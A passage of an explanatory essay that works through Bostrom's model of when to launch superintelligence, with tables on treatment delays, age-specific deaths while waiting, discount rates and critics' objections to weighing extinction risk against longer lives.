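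It is easy to add a delay of *L* years. Until the treatments arrive, people die at the old rate of 1 in 40 a year, so the share still alive at the end is *s* = e^(−*L*/40), and:

Average remaining life = 40 × (1 − *s*) + 1,400 × *s*

Only the first row below is Bostrom's. The others are illustrative calculations from his death rates.

| Years from launch to treatments | Share who die waiting | Average remaining life | Risk below which launching raises the average |
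| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 1,240 years | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22% | 1,100 years | 96.4% |
| 20 | 39% | 860 years | 95.4% |
| 40 | 63% | 540 years | 92.6% |

More than a fifth of the people in this model die during a ten-year delay, but the delay hardly changes the conclusion, because 1,100 years is still vastly more than 40. This result depends mostly on the enormous lifespan. Bostrom also considers a modest case in which people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60. In that case, launching raises the average only if the risk is below 33%, or below 28% after a ten-year delay.

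### Who would die waiting

The 22% is too high for the real world. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to some 620 million in ten years, or 7% to 8% of everyone alive. The model's figure is much higher because in it a child and a 90-year-old have the same chance of dying each year.

This error makes the delay look worse for the average person than it is and hides how unevenly the deaths would be distributed. The next table shows the chance of dying before the treatments arrive, using the death rates from the aging trials discussed earlier, which are 2% a year at age 70 and double with every eight years of age.

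| Age when the wait begins | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 20-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | under 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 70 | 12% | 27% | 66% |
| 80 | 26% | 53% | 92% |

A healthy 30-year-old would very likely survive a delay of either five or twenty years. An 80-year-old has about a three in four chance of surviving five years and about a one in twelve chance of surviving twenty. People who are already ill can be worse off. Patients with the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat typically live three to four years after diagnosis, and if their death rate stayed the same, about one in seven would survive a ten-year delay.

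Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason than others to want superintelligence launched early, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner. But an early launch helps them only if treatments follow quickly. Even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, half of today's 80-year-olds would die before they could benefit if treatments took ten years.

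### Does the delay change when to launch?

In his next model, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait about eight months before launching. If treatments arrive ten years after the launch, the same calculation gives nine months. The two answers are close because each extra year before the launch leads to the same share of lives lost, whether treatments come immediately afterward or ten years later.

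The result changes if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes a year of life count about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it. The last centuries of a very long life then count for almost nothing, and the next few decades count for a lot. The best plan is now to wait 2.6 years before launch if there is no delay, and about 5.9 years if there is a ten-year delay. If safety work could not reduce the risk at all, the ten-year delay would lower the highest risk worth taking from 44% to 31%. At this discount rate, leaving out the delay makes an early launch look much better than it is.

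A medical breakthrough before the launch of superintelligence would also favor waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years making AI safer, with fewer deaths from waiting than a ten-year delay would cause today. So it matters whether general AI can deliver strong medicines before anyone builds superintelligence.

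Shortening trials would also help. In the simple model, reducing the delay from ten years to five raises average remaining life by 13%, about as much as halving a 20% risk of catastrophe would. With real death rates, the gain is only about a third as large, but faster trials would carry none of the danger of an early launch.

Critics object more to the model's ethics than to its arithmetic. Because it counts only average years of life, it treats a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The gamble is even worse in one respect, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children. Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it omits. He deliberately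 excludes future generations to study the interests of people now alive. He cautions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In the models with safety progress, the best launch date can also carry an alarming risk. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted version is after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Critics would wait several more decades for the risk to become small. In the model, that would be a mistake, because most people alive today would die first.

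Another objection is that people who reran the model every year would never launch, because the recommended wait would always be another three years. This would be true only if safety work made no progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years when the model is rerun a year later, so the launch date stays the same.
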